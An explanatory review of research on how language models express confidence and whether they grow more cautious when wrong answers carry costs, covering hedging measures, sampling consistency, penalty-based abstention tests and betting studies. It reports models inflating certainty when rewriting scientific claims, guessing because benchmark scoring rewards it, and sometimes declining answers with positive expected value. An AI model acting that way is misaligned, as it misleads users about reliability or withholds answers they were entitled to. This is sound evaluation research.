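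In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the disagreement between readers by describing the spread of their interpretations as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The mean, α / (α + β), is how sure the sentence sounds on average, and the sum α + β shows how closely readers agree. The mean is 0.75 both when α = 3 and β = 1 and when α = 30 and β = 10, but readers agree much more closely in the second case. For a chatbot with many users, a hedge that half of them read as 30% and half as 70% is worse than one that everyone reads as 50%.

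### Comparing two versions of a claim

Judges may find it easier to say which of two sentences sounds surer than to score each one alone. Belem and colleagues tried an existing program that scores single sentences and found that its scores bunched near the top. The program gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it.

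They therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare each original text with a model's rewrite, without telling it which was which. It rated which text was more certain on a five-point scale, from one text being clearly more certain to the other being clearly more certain. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts picked different texts as more certain. To check these verdicts, they had 129 people judge 240 of the pairs. The people agreed only weakly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts correlated with the average human opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so it predicted the average at least as well as one more person would have.

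The researchers tested whether five models preserve the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. The models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and rewrote them in the style of the New York Times. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the original.

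| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The changes were mostly towards greater certainty. In seven of the ten combinations of model and subject (science or X-rays), certainty rose at least 1.5 times as often as it fell. Repeated paraphrasing strengthened this tendency for the X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. When the prompt included an instruction to preserve certainty and two others about meaning and accuracy, increases and decreases were roughly equal, but certainty still changed in about 40% of the science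 rewrites.

Estimates of how often rewriting changes a text's certainty depend heavily on the measure. When Belem and colleagues counted only the rewrites that the judge called clearly more or less certain, the range for news-style rewrites fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. A program that scores each text separately found changes in 39% of Claude Haiku's news-style rewrites, about half the judge's figure. The tendency towards greater certainty is better established than any of the percentages, since it also appeared in four of the five models under the stricter count.

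Models changed the X-ray sentences less, but these results don't show how models respond to stakes, because a comparison between subject areas can't isolate their effect. The researchers suggest that models changed these sentences less because they have no earlier knowledge of a particular patient's X-ray that could replace what the report says.

### Estimating how sure the model is

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with its answer. The number is precise, but it is still expressed confidence, and asking for it changes the conversation because users rarely do so. The number may also carry little information. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Tao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

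Token probabilities come from the process that produces the text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Yeh and colleagues combine these into one score for a reply of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

score = exp[(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n].

One measure of a model's confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which keeps long replies from scoring low merely because they are long. Suppose the tokens in "It keeps for ten days" have probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 1. The score is about 0.72. But "ten" may have only 0.5 because the model would otherwise have written "10", and "It" only 0.6 because the reply might have started with "Augmentin". The score therefore mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about phrasing. Users of many commercial models also can't see these probabilities.

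Sampling consistency avoids both problems by comparing what repeated answers mean. Yona and colleagues put the same question to the model 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original claim. If A is the claim and k is the number of new answers, then

confidence in A = 1 − (number of answers that contradict A) / k.

Suppose the model first says that Augmentin keeps for ten days, then gives 20 more answers. Sixteen agree, including "10 days" and "I think it's ten days", three say 14 days, and one says seven. Four answers contradict the claim, so the model's confidence is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. The hedge in "I think it's ten days" doesn't affect this score, so an evaluator can compare the score with the model's wording. A second language model decides which answers contradict the claim. In a check of 100 examples, the resulting scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based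 on the researchers' own labels. For longer replies, Liu and Cohan check each sentence against every new reply in full.

Refusals also cause trouble here, because an answer like "Please ask your pharmacist" contradicts nothing. A model that said ten days in 12 of the 20 new answers and declined in the other eight would therefore score 1.00. Yeh and colleagues instead group the answers by meaning and use the share in the largest group, which would give 0.60 if the refusals formed their own group. In a test of stakes, if mentioning a child made the model decline more often, the first method could show no loss of confidence and the second a large loss, although the model might be just as sure of the ten days. Reporting refusals separately would avoid this confusion.

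With only 20 samples, chance also affects the score noticeably. At a true value of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.09, so scores of 0.80 in one conversation and 0.70 in another don't show a real difference. To detect one, an evaluator would need many questions or many more samples. The sampling settings also have to match across conversations. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely wording, and lowering it makes answers agree more without making the model better informed.

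### When the model is consistently wrong

Agreement among answers doesn't make them correct. A model that had confused Augmentin with Amoxil might answer 14 days all 20 times and score 1.00. The score may accurately reflect the model's confidence, but a reader who took it as evidence for the answer would be misled.

Tan, Sun and colleagues studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Today's leading models are newer and larger than these, so the frequencies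 may not carry over.

Most of the usual methods for finding wrong answers do much worse at catching self-consistent errors. A method can be scored by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a method based on sampling scored 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The score for token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and the score for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and taking the probability of "True", fell from 0.76 to 0.63.

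A second model can help, because different models tend to make different consistent mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5 14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made one. For a test of stakes, though, the simplest protection is to use questions with known answers, such as the one on the Augmentin label. An evaluator can then record both whether the answer was right and how sure the model was.

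### How well the wording matches the facts

Tao and colleagues compared hedges, percentages and sampling on the same questions. They asked models for a one-sentence answer, first with a prompt that didn't mention uncertainty and then with an added instruction to hedge when unsure. Their small program turned the wording of each reply into a confidence score, which they compared with the share of answers that were correct.

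Their main measure was expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that sounded 100% sure every time and was right 40% of the time would have an error of 0.60. These are some of the results on SimpleQA, where lower is better:

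| Model | Wording, default prompt | Wording, told to hedge when unsure | Stated percentage | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The default wording of these 2025 models was a poor guide to whether they were right. The instruction to hedge made it a better guide for most of them, especially Claude Sonnet 4, but made almost no difference for GPT-5. Some models can therefore hedge more usefully than they do by default, and adding one sentence to the prompt may be enough to make them do so. Describing the stakes in the prompt might have a similar effect if the model took it as a request for caution.

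The improvement has two possible explanations besides better hedging. Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the calibration error, so a model could improve its score by declining questions it would have got wrong. This may have happened, since a similar instruction raised refusals from 1% to 10% in the earlier study by Yona and colleagues. A model that had been overconfident throughout could also reduce its error by hedging everything. Claude Sonnet 4 did more than add hedges uniformly, because the chance that one of its correct answers sounded more confident than a wrong one rose from 0.62 to 0.82, with refusals counted as zero confidence.

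### Why an evaluator needs both measurements

Tao and colleagues conclude from the improvement that models are aware of their uncertainty but need a prompt to express it. Comparing wording with correctness supports this only indirectly. A more direct test compares the wording of each answer with the model's internal confidence in it. Yona and colleagues did this with a score they call faithfulness, which for a reply with a single claim is

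faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

The score gives each level of confidence equal weight, so a model can't do well just by being sure of most answers. A model that always answers flatly gets about 0.5. Models tested in 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and the best result with instructions to hedge was 0.70. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

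Even this score can't show how a model responds to stakes, because it combines decisiveness and confidence into one number. Suppose the model's confidence in the ten days is 0.9 in both conversations. It answers the quiz player flatly, with a decisiveness of 1.0, and tells the parent "probably", with a decisiveness of 0.8. Decisiveness differs from confidence by 0.1 each time, so faithfulness is 0.9 in both conversations and doesn't reflect the change in wording. An evaluator has to report decisiveness and confidence separately.

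Wording can change while confidence stays the same. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that aims to teach a model to add suitable hedges without changing how often it gives each answer. Belem and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the scientific claims the models had rewritten. Whether a model agreed with a claim had almost no relation to whether its rewrite sounded more or less certain.

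Suppose a model tells a parent "It probably keeps for ten days" and tells a quiz player "It keeps for ten days". The evaluator should sample more answers in each conversation. If about 90% say ten days in both, the model was equally sure and only spoke more carefully to the parent. If the share falls from 90% to 65% when the user mentions a child, and similar drops appear across many questions, the model became less sure, and it might also have hedged in the quiz at 65%.

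## Do models grow more cautious when wrong answers carry a stated cost?

Most experiments on stakes and language models set a scoring penalty for wrong answers and check whether the model declines more questions as the penalty rises. Most models tested so far responded weakly to the size of the penalty or not at all, and a plausible reason is the way developers score them.

### Why guessing usually pays

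Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than declining to answer and sometimes scores better.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. The first declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on them, gets about 10 right and scores about 70. It ranks higher, although it can reliably answer no more questions than the first and has given about 30 wrong answers. Developers who train and select models on such scores will favour the one that guesses.

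Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a version in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and declining scores the target, t. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p, so it should answer only when p is above t. This is the familiar penalty rule on a different scale. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A target of 75% is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 points, and a target of 90% to a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, the guesser in the example would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the other model would still score 60.

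The argument explains why a model might have a habit of answering, but a model that learned to guess when wrong answers carried no penalty could still stop guessing when told that errors lose points.

### Ten models and a rising penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with their RiskEval framework. They told each of ten models that it was a careful expert test-taker and that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, and "ABSTAIN" scored 0. The model also had to give its confidence as a number. They changed only the penalty between versions of the prompt, raising it to as much as 100 points.

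The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, on which most of these models get few answers right; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The commercial models were smaller, cheaper ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The rest were openly available, and two of them reason at length before answering.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the share of questions they declined hardly changed either. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when it is 100, so the models should have declined most questions on a test this hard.

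Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare each decision with the model's own stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model did what its stated confidence and the penalty together required. Normalized regret measures how far off the other decisions were. It is 0 when the decision was consistent, and otherwise

normalized regret = |stated confidence − threshold|.

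Suppose the penalty is 9, so the threshold is 90%, and a model answers a question after stating 70% confidence. At that confidence, its expected score is 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 points, while declining would have scored 0. Dividing this 2-point loss by 10 (one plus the penalty) gives 0.20, the gap between 90% and 70%. The division lets the researchers compare small and large penalties. They divide the points that a model actually scored in the same way to get its normalized utility.

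These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column gives the normalized utility each model would have had if the researchers had applied the threshold to its stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Normalized utility | Utility if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
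| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-mini would have avoided most of its losses by acting on its own stated confidence. But all ten models would still have scored below 0, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was too high. Normalized regret doesn't measure this overconfidence. Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest regret of the ten but one of the worse scores, because it was wrongly sure of most of its answers, and a model that is sure should answer.

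Wang and colleagues write that the models "almost never abstain", which seems too strong for GPT-5-mini. If a model answers every question, its normalized utility equals its accuracy minus the threshold. GPT-5-mini would have needed about 40% accuracy to reach −0.537 that way, but its confidence and calibration figures suggest accuracy closer to 10%. It probably declined a substantial minority of questions, but at about the same rate whatever the penalty.

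The models were nearly always right on the school mathematics problems, which were among the easier tests, so answering was usually the best choice even at high penalties. GPT-5-nano got about 97% of these problems right but gave an average confidence of only 81%. At high penalties its policy consistency was only 2%, because it kept answering when its stated confidence was too low to justify it. It scored slightly higher this way than it would have by following its stated confidence.

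In a second version of the prompt, the researchers asked the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but abstention and regret followed nearly the same curves as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that the habit of answering is too ingrained for simple instructions to change, which fits the argument about scoring.

### Whether the models can do the calculation

A model might ignore a penalty because it can't work out what the penalty implies. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models from 2024, the larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The researchers used four-option multiple-choice questions and varied the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Refusing always scored 0.

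In the researchers' most extreme setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused to answer only 6–42% of the time. When they replaced the questions with a gamble among four options, worded in 100 different ways but with the same payoffs, the researchers found that the same models refused 93–99% of the time.

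The models could therefore handle the payoffs when that was their only task. Wu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining three skills: answering the question, estimating confidence and weighing expected gains. But in the extreme setting, refusing is best however sure the model is, so poor self-knowledge can't explain the failure there. The models seem to have answered simply because they were given a question.

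The researchers got better results by splitting the task into separate prompts. In the first, the model answered the question with no mention of risk. In the next, it estimated the probability that its answer was right, and in the last, it was given the payoffs and decided whether to submit the answer. The table gives average scores for the six models, where 1 means every answer was correct and 0 is the score for refusing everything. The high-risk columns use 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, and the low-risk column uses 8 and −1.

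| Prompt | Medical exam, high risk | General knowledge, high risk | Graduate science, high risk | Graduate science, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of risk | −0.619 | −0.412 | −3.661 | 0.410 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.573 | −0.361 | −3.471 | 0.400 |
| All steps in one prompt | −0.600 | −0.389 | −3.434 | 0.392 |
| Separate prompts | −0.162 | 0.012 | −1.312 | 0.364 |

Neither stating the payoffs nor listing the steps in a single prompt helped much. The models calculated expected values far more often when the steps were split into separate prompts. When they didn't calculate, they could also be too cautious. In one example, a model was 95% sure of its answer but declined to give it because the penalty was 8 points, although answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.55 points.

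At low risk, splitting the task lowered scores. With 8 points for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, even a blind guess among four options earns 1.25 points on average, or 0.156 on the scale in the table. The models still sometimes refused to answer. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.320 with no mention of risk to 0.140 with separate prompts, below the average for random guessing. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse when guessing has a positive expected score.

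The results were similar for two models that reason before answering. On the graduate science questions at high risk, separate prompts raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. Longer reasoning alone did not lead either model to handle the penalty well.

### When abstention rises for another reason

A prompt that includes a penalty for wrong answers must also include permission to decline. That permission alone can change a model's behaviour, so a model that declines more often may not be responding to the penalty. Moon separated the two effects in openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 versions saved at different stages of training.

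Moon stated a confidence target and, in some prompts, added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a target of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, though a higher target should make models abstain more. An evaluator who compared a plain prompt with one containing both the target and the line would have seen a large rise in caution, almost all of it due to the added line.

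Another of Moon's checks works without knowing how confident a model is. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same should never decline a question at a target of 50% and then answer it at 90%. One of the 12 versions broke this rule on as many as 40% of questions.

Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they did not have to estimate this themselves. A model told 80%, for example, should have given the answer under a target of 50% and withheld it under a target of 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the average was 0.037. These small models apparently struggled even to compare two stated percentages, whereas the larger models in the gambling task did well on their own version of the calculation. The small models had to choose between two letters without first writing out any reasoning, which may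 have made the comparison harder.

Among the small models, versions of OLMo 3 declined 48–70% of the questions at a target of 75% without the extra line, while versions of Tulu 3 declined 5–6%. All 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question. A habit of guessing can explain why Tulu 3 answered so much, but not why OLMo 3 ignored the target while declining about half the questions or more.

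Larger models have responded somewhat to a stated target. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues reported in 2026 that four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but that at targets of 75% and 90% each model still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

The clearest evidence that models act on their confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the four options, without allowing it to abstain. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The earlier confidence predicted which questions a model would decline far better than the other explanations they tested.

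They also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They measured the difference between its internal activity on questions where it was sure and on questions where it was unsure. On new questions, Gemma abstained less when they added this difference to its activity and more when they subtracted it.

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if that confidence fell below a stated threshold. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher. This task was easier than RiskEval's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Here the models were given the threshold and the steps for applying it, whereas in RiskEval they had to derive the threshold from a penalty. The steps resemble the ones that helped in the experiment with separate prompts.

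Even so, Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in this study when the threshold was only 10%. If one of four options is correct, a model's top choice should have at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the instruction would almost never have abstained. GPT-4o had some general tendency to decline when unsure, and changing the threshold only partly adjusted it.

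### Training a model to follow the stated cost

If ordinary scoring teaches models to guess, penalising wrong answers might teach them to take the penalty into account. An earlier team tried this by giving a model a different confidence target in each training prompt and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model answered wrongly at about the same rate whatever the target.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training method. For each question, the method samples a group of replies and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each reply.

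Suppose a group has six correct replies and two wrong ones. The wrong replies score −1 with a target of 50% and −9 with a target of 90%. After the division, the correct replies come out at 0.58 and the wrong ones at −1.73 in both cases, because the larger penalty also increases the spread that the scores are divided by. Most groups had only one or two different scores, so the model got almost no information about what the target meant.

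He and colleagues left out the division. The wrong replies in the example then score −1.5 under the lower target and −7.5 under the higher one. Because very large penalties can make training unstable, they also gradually scaled down the scores at high targets without changing the best decision.

With this method, a small Qwen model learned to respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the earlier method or with a fixed penalty hardly changed. An accuracy of 81% still falls short of the 90% target, but the result is strong evidence that a single model can adapt to different penalties for wrong answers.

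### Bets as a measure of confidence

Researchers can also ask a model to bet and let it set the stakes. Two studies that did this seem to conflict on whether models' bets match their beliefs.

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. They only made predictions in one condition, while in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency on each prediction, at even odds, and tried to end with as much as possible. They started with 1,000,000 and learned the results after each of four rounds.

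The models were right more often when they bet more. They won 74% of their bets of up to 1,000 coins, 76% of those up to 10,000 and 89% of those up to 40,000. They won 168 of the 170 bets above 40,000, about 99%. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a study.

Some of the link between bet size and accuracy probably comes from the rules. A model's bets in a round could not total more than its balance, so with 150 bets to make, it could stake at most about 6,700 coins per bet on average in the first round. By the start of the fourth, the average balance was 4.3 million coins, which raised that limit to nearly 29,000. Over the same rounds, feedback helped the models raise their accuracy from 75% to 87%. Models could therefore bet more in later rounds, when their predictions were more accurate overall. One model also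 staked a single coin on every question in its first round, so 150 of the 871 smallest bets did not reflect its confidence in particular answers.

Four of the six models that answered the questions were right at least 90% of the time, so betting heavily on them was fairly safe. To win those bets, a predictor mainly had to recognise a strong model from its description and spot easy questions.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared models' bets with their stated beliefs. They asked seven models to estimate the probability of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models a market price and had them bet part of an imaginary $100. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, with the market at 45.4%.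 A model that had put the probability at 60% should have bet on "yes", because the market price was below its estimate.

No model's bets matched its earlier estimates more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their estimates more than half the time. When Pal and colleagues replaced the event with a fair coin toss, GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models placed the best possible bets, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle for the stronger models.

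The same models bet fairly consistently. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising expected money to a more cautious one, the directions of the bets under the two goals correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90. This suggests that the models had reasonably steady estimates while betting, but that these differed from the ones they had given earlier. The difference may come from the prompts. In the betting prompt, the researchers asked the model to form its own estimate again, now with the market price in view and room to reason. For one of their measures of belief, the model had earlier answered with a single letter. Where an estimate was close to the market price, even a small change would have reversed the bet.

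The two studies can both be right. Todasco had the model make a prediction and a bet together, then compared the size of the bet with whether the prediction came true. Pal and colleagues compared the direction of a bet with an estimate from a different prompt. A model could bet more on its surer predictions and still give a different probability when asked another way. Todasco's questions were also mostly easy to predict and came with feedback, while Pal and colleagues' forecasting questions had no known answers.

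Neither study shows how models respond to stakes that someone else sets. When a model chooses the size of its bet, the bet is another way of expressing confidence, like a percentage or a hedge. To test whether stakes change how a model expresses confidence, a researcher has to fix the stakes and let the model choose its reply.

### From points to conversation

RiskEval's experiments don't support the conclusion that a chatbot will answer the parent with the Augmentin bottle as flatly as it answers the quiz player, though they give some reason to worry that it might.

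Penalty points may not work as stakes for a model. A model that ignores a 100-point penalty might still answer carefully when a question mentions a sick child, because the text and feedback it learned from contain many examples of people being careful about children's medicine and few of anyone declining an exam question. A stated penalty is easier in one respect, though, because the model doesn't have to infer how bad an error would be. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that risk usually appears in ordinary language, but leave open how models respond to risk described that way.

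Another weak point is that policy consistency and regret both assume that a model's stated confidence is its real estimate. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and the probabilities of the options each helped to predict abstention, but that both captured only part of the information about confidence inside the model. If GPT-5-mini states 67% but its internal estimate is closer to 95%, it isn't acting against that estimate when it answers at a penalty of 10.

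The claim that these models did not adjust to the penalty is more secure than any figure for how badly they ignored their own confidence. A model that followed the rule would need to be only 9% sure to answer when the penalty was 0.1, but 99% sure when it was 100. It would decline more questions as the penalty rose unless hardly any of its confidence estimates fell between those two figures. The models' abstention rate stayed flat, and for that exception to explain it on Humanity's Last Exam, they would have to be nearly certain about a great many wrong answers.

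The commercial models in the RiskEval, refusal and betting experiments all came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But greater ability wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, larger models did not consistently calculate expected values more often when they had to do everything in one prompt.

These experiments differ most from conversation in that they let a model abstain but don't score hedging. In RiskEval, another model extracted the final answer and the stated confidence from each reply, and a judge marked the answer right or wrong. "It probably keeps for ten days" would therefore have scored the same as "It keeps for ten days". If a model had added "probably" as the penalty rose, without lowering its stated confidence, the results would have shown no change. A hedge is sometimes the best reply, but a points experiment could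 test for it only if a hedged answer had its own score.

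## Do models hedge more when the conversation describes serious consequences?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would ask a model the same factual question twice, changing only the sentence about what depends on the answer, and measure how firmly the model worded each reply. For the Augmentin question, one message would mention a quiz and the other a child's dose, with the same product and tone. Researchers have run the scoring version of this test many times, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind". When researchers have described consequences in words, they have usually also changed something else, such as the subject, the illness or the user's mood, and most have measured something other than hedging.

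The evidence is therefore indirect. It suggests that models respond to serious consequences but don't reliably hedge more. Depending on the experiment, they disclosed more, stopped giving numbers, or showed no consistent change.

### Advice at low and high stakes

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) come closest to a direct test in *ContextAdapt*. They built 144 scenarios in which a professional has to decide, for example, whether to tell a patient something or keep a confidence. Each situation had a version with minor consequences and a version with serious ones. Sometimes the seriousness of a harm changes what the professional rule requires or allows, since a professional may be free to break a confidence only if the danger is grave enough. The researchers therefore kept both versions on the same side of any such threshold, so that the right action stayed the same.

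Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and several from the Llama and Gemma families, responded to each scenario ten times. A panel of three models then compared each recommended action with professional codes and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial or hedged match and 0 for a mismatch. The average score was 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. Naming the profession, or making the model an adviser instead of the decision-maker, changed it by only about one point.

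Most of the gap came from a minority of cases, of which the medical ones are the most informative. When a patient lacked information with serious consequences, the models reliably recommended telling the patient. When the consequences were minor, several often did not, although the duty to be candid was the same. Llama 3.1 70B recommended telling the patient 100% of the time at high stakes but only 8.8% at low stakes. On medical confidentiality, where the right action was to keep the secret, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes. Gemma 3 27B kept the secret 92.5% of the time at low stakes and 30.0% at high stakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute both results to severity making models more likely to disclose.

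A model can disclose more when the stakes are higher without hedging more. It might tell the parent, but not the quiz player, that old suspension loses potency, and still state the ten days flatly to both. The scoring doesn't show whether hedging also changed, because it gives hedged and partly correct answers the same label. But hedging can't be the main reason for Llama's collapse. Even if its entire 8.8% score came from half-marks, at most 17.6% of its replies were partial matches, so at least 82% recommended the wrong action.

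The average gap looks fairly reliable, since it stayed between 9 and 11 points with each judge. Gaps in individual cases are less reliable, and one of 78 points, on keeping national security information confidential, disappeared when GPT-5.6 Luna was the only judge. All three judges were also among the models tested, and no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios.

In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) recorded the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. They then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the model's activity made its replies to low-stakes questions more cautious, with words such as "carefully". Subtracting it made replies to high-stakes questions more directive.

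The two sets of prompts differed in subject as well as stakes, so this isn't good evidence that a sense of stakes drives hedging. In one published example, the question is whether to take a 20-minute walk or do some stretching, and the altered model replies with advice about the cost of a new laptop. The difference the researchers added therefore included a good deal of subject matter, and the caution may have come from that rather than from the stakes.

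### The same forecast in six settings

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, directly measured which words models choose. They tested nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates from an imaginary prediction program. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

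The estimates came from 100 Beta distributions, which combined ten peaks between 5% and 95% with ten degrees of spread. The researchers used the same distributions across all six settings, ten versions of the instructions and ten temperatures, and repeated each run ten times. The table shows how they classified the settings, and its last column shows whether people would want the event to happen.

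| Event being forecast | Stakes | Who is affected | Would people want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic flood | High | Population | No |
| Cancer | High | Individual | No |
| Severe allergic reaction to a drug | High | Individual | No |
| A bet going the gambler's way | Medium | Individual | Yes |
| A good restaurant | Low | Individual | Yes |
| Northern lights for night hikers | Low | Population | Yes |

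The setting affected how well most of the models matched words to numbers, but the effect differed from model to model. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues grouped the scores by stakes, they found that higher stakes did not consistently raise or lower them. GPT-5.4 hardly varied between settings and always chose the same phrases when it saw the same estimates again. Any effect in this study is therefore specific to particular settings and models, with no sign that it depends on the stakes.

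But the scores could easily have missed a change in caution. Calibration here means that a model moves up the list of phrases as the numbers rise, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. The researchers calculated the scores separately for each setting. Suppose a model calls an 85% chance of a good restaurant "very likely" and a 65% chance "likely", but calls an 85% chance of cancer "likely" and a 65% chance "about as likely as not". The phrases are in the right order in both settings, so the model could earn the same score in each while speaking one step more guardedly about cancer.

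The paper also charts the phrases each model chose in each setting, but it compares high and low stakes using only the scores. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that models may speak more cautiously about illness and floods than about entertainment, but only as a possible explanation for differences between settings.

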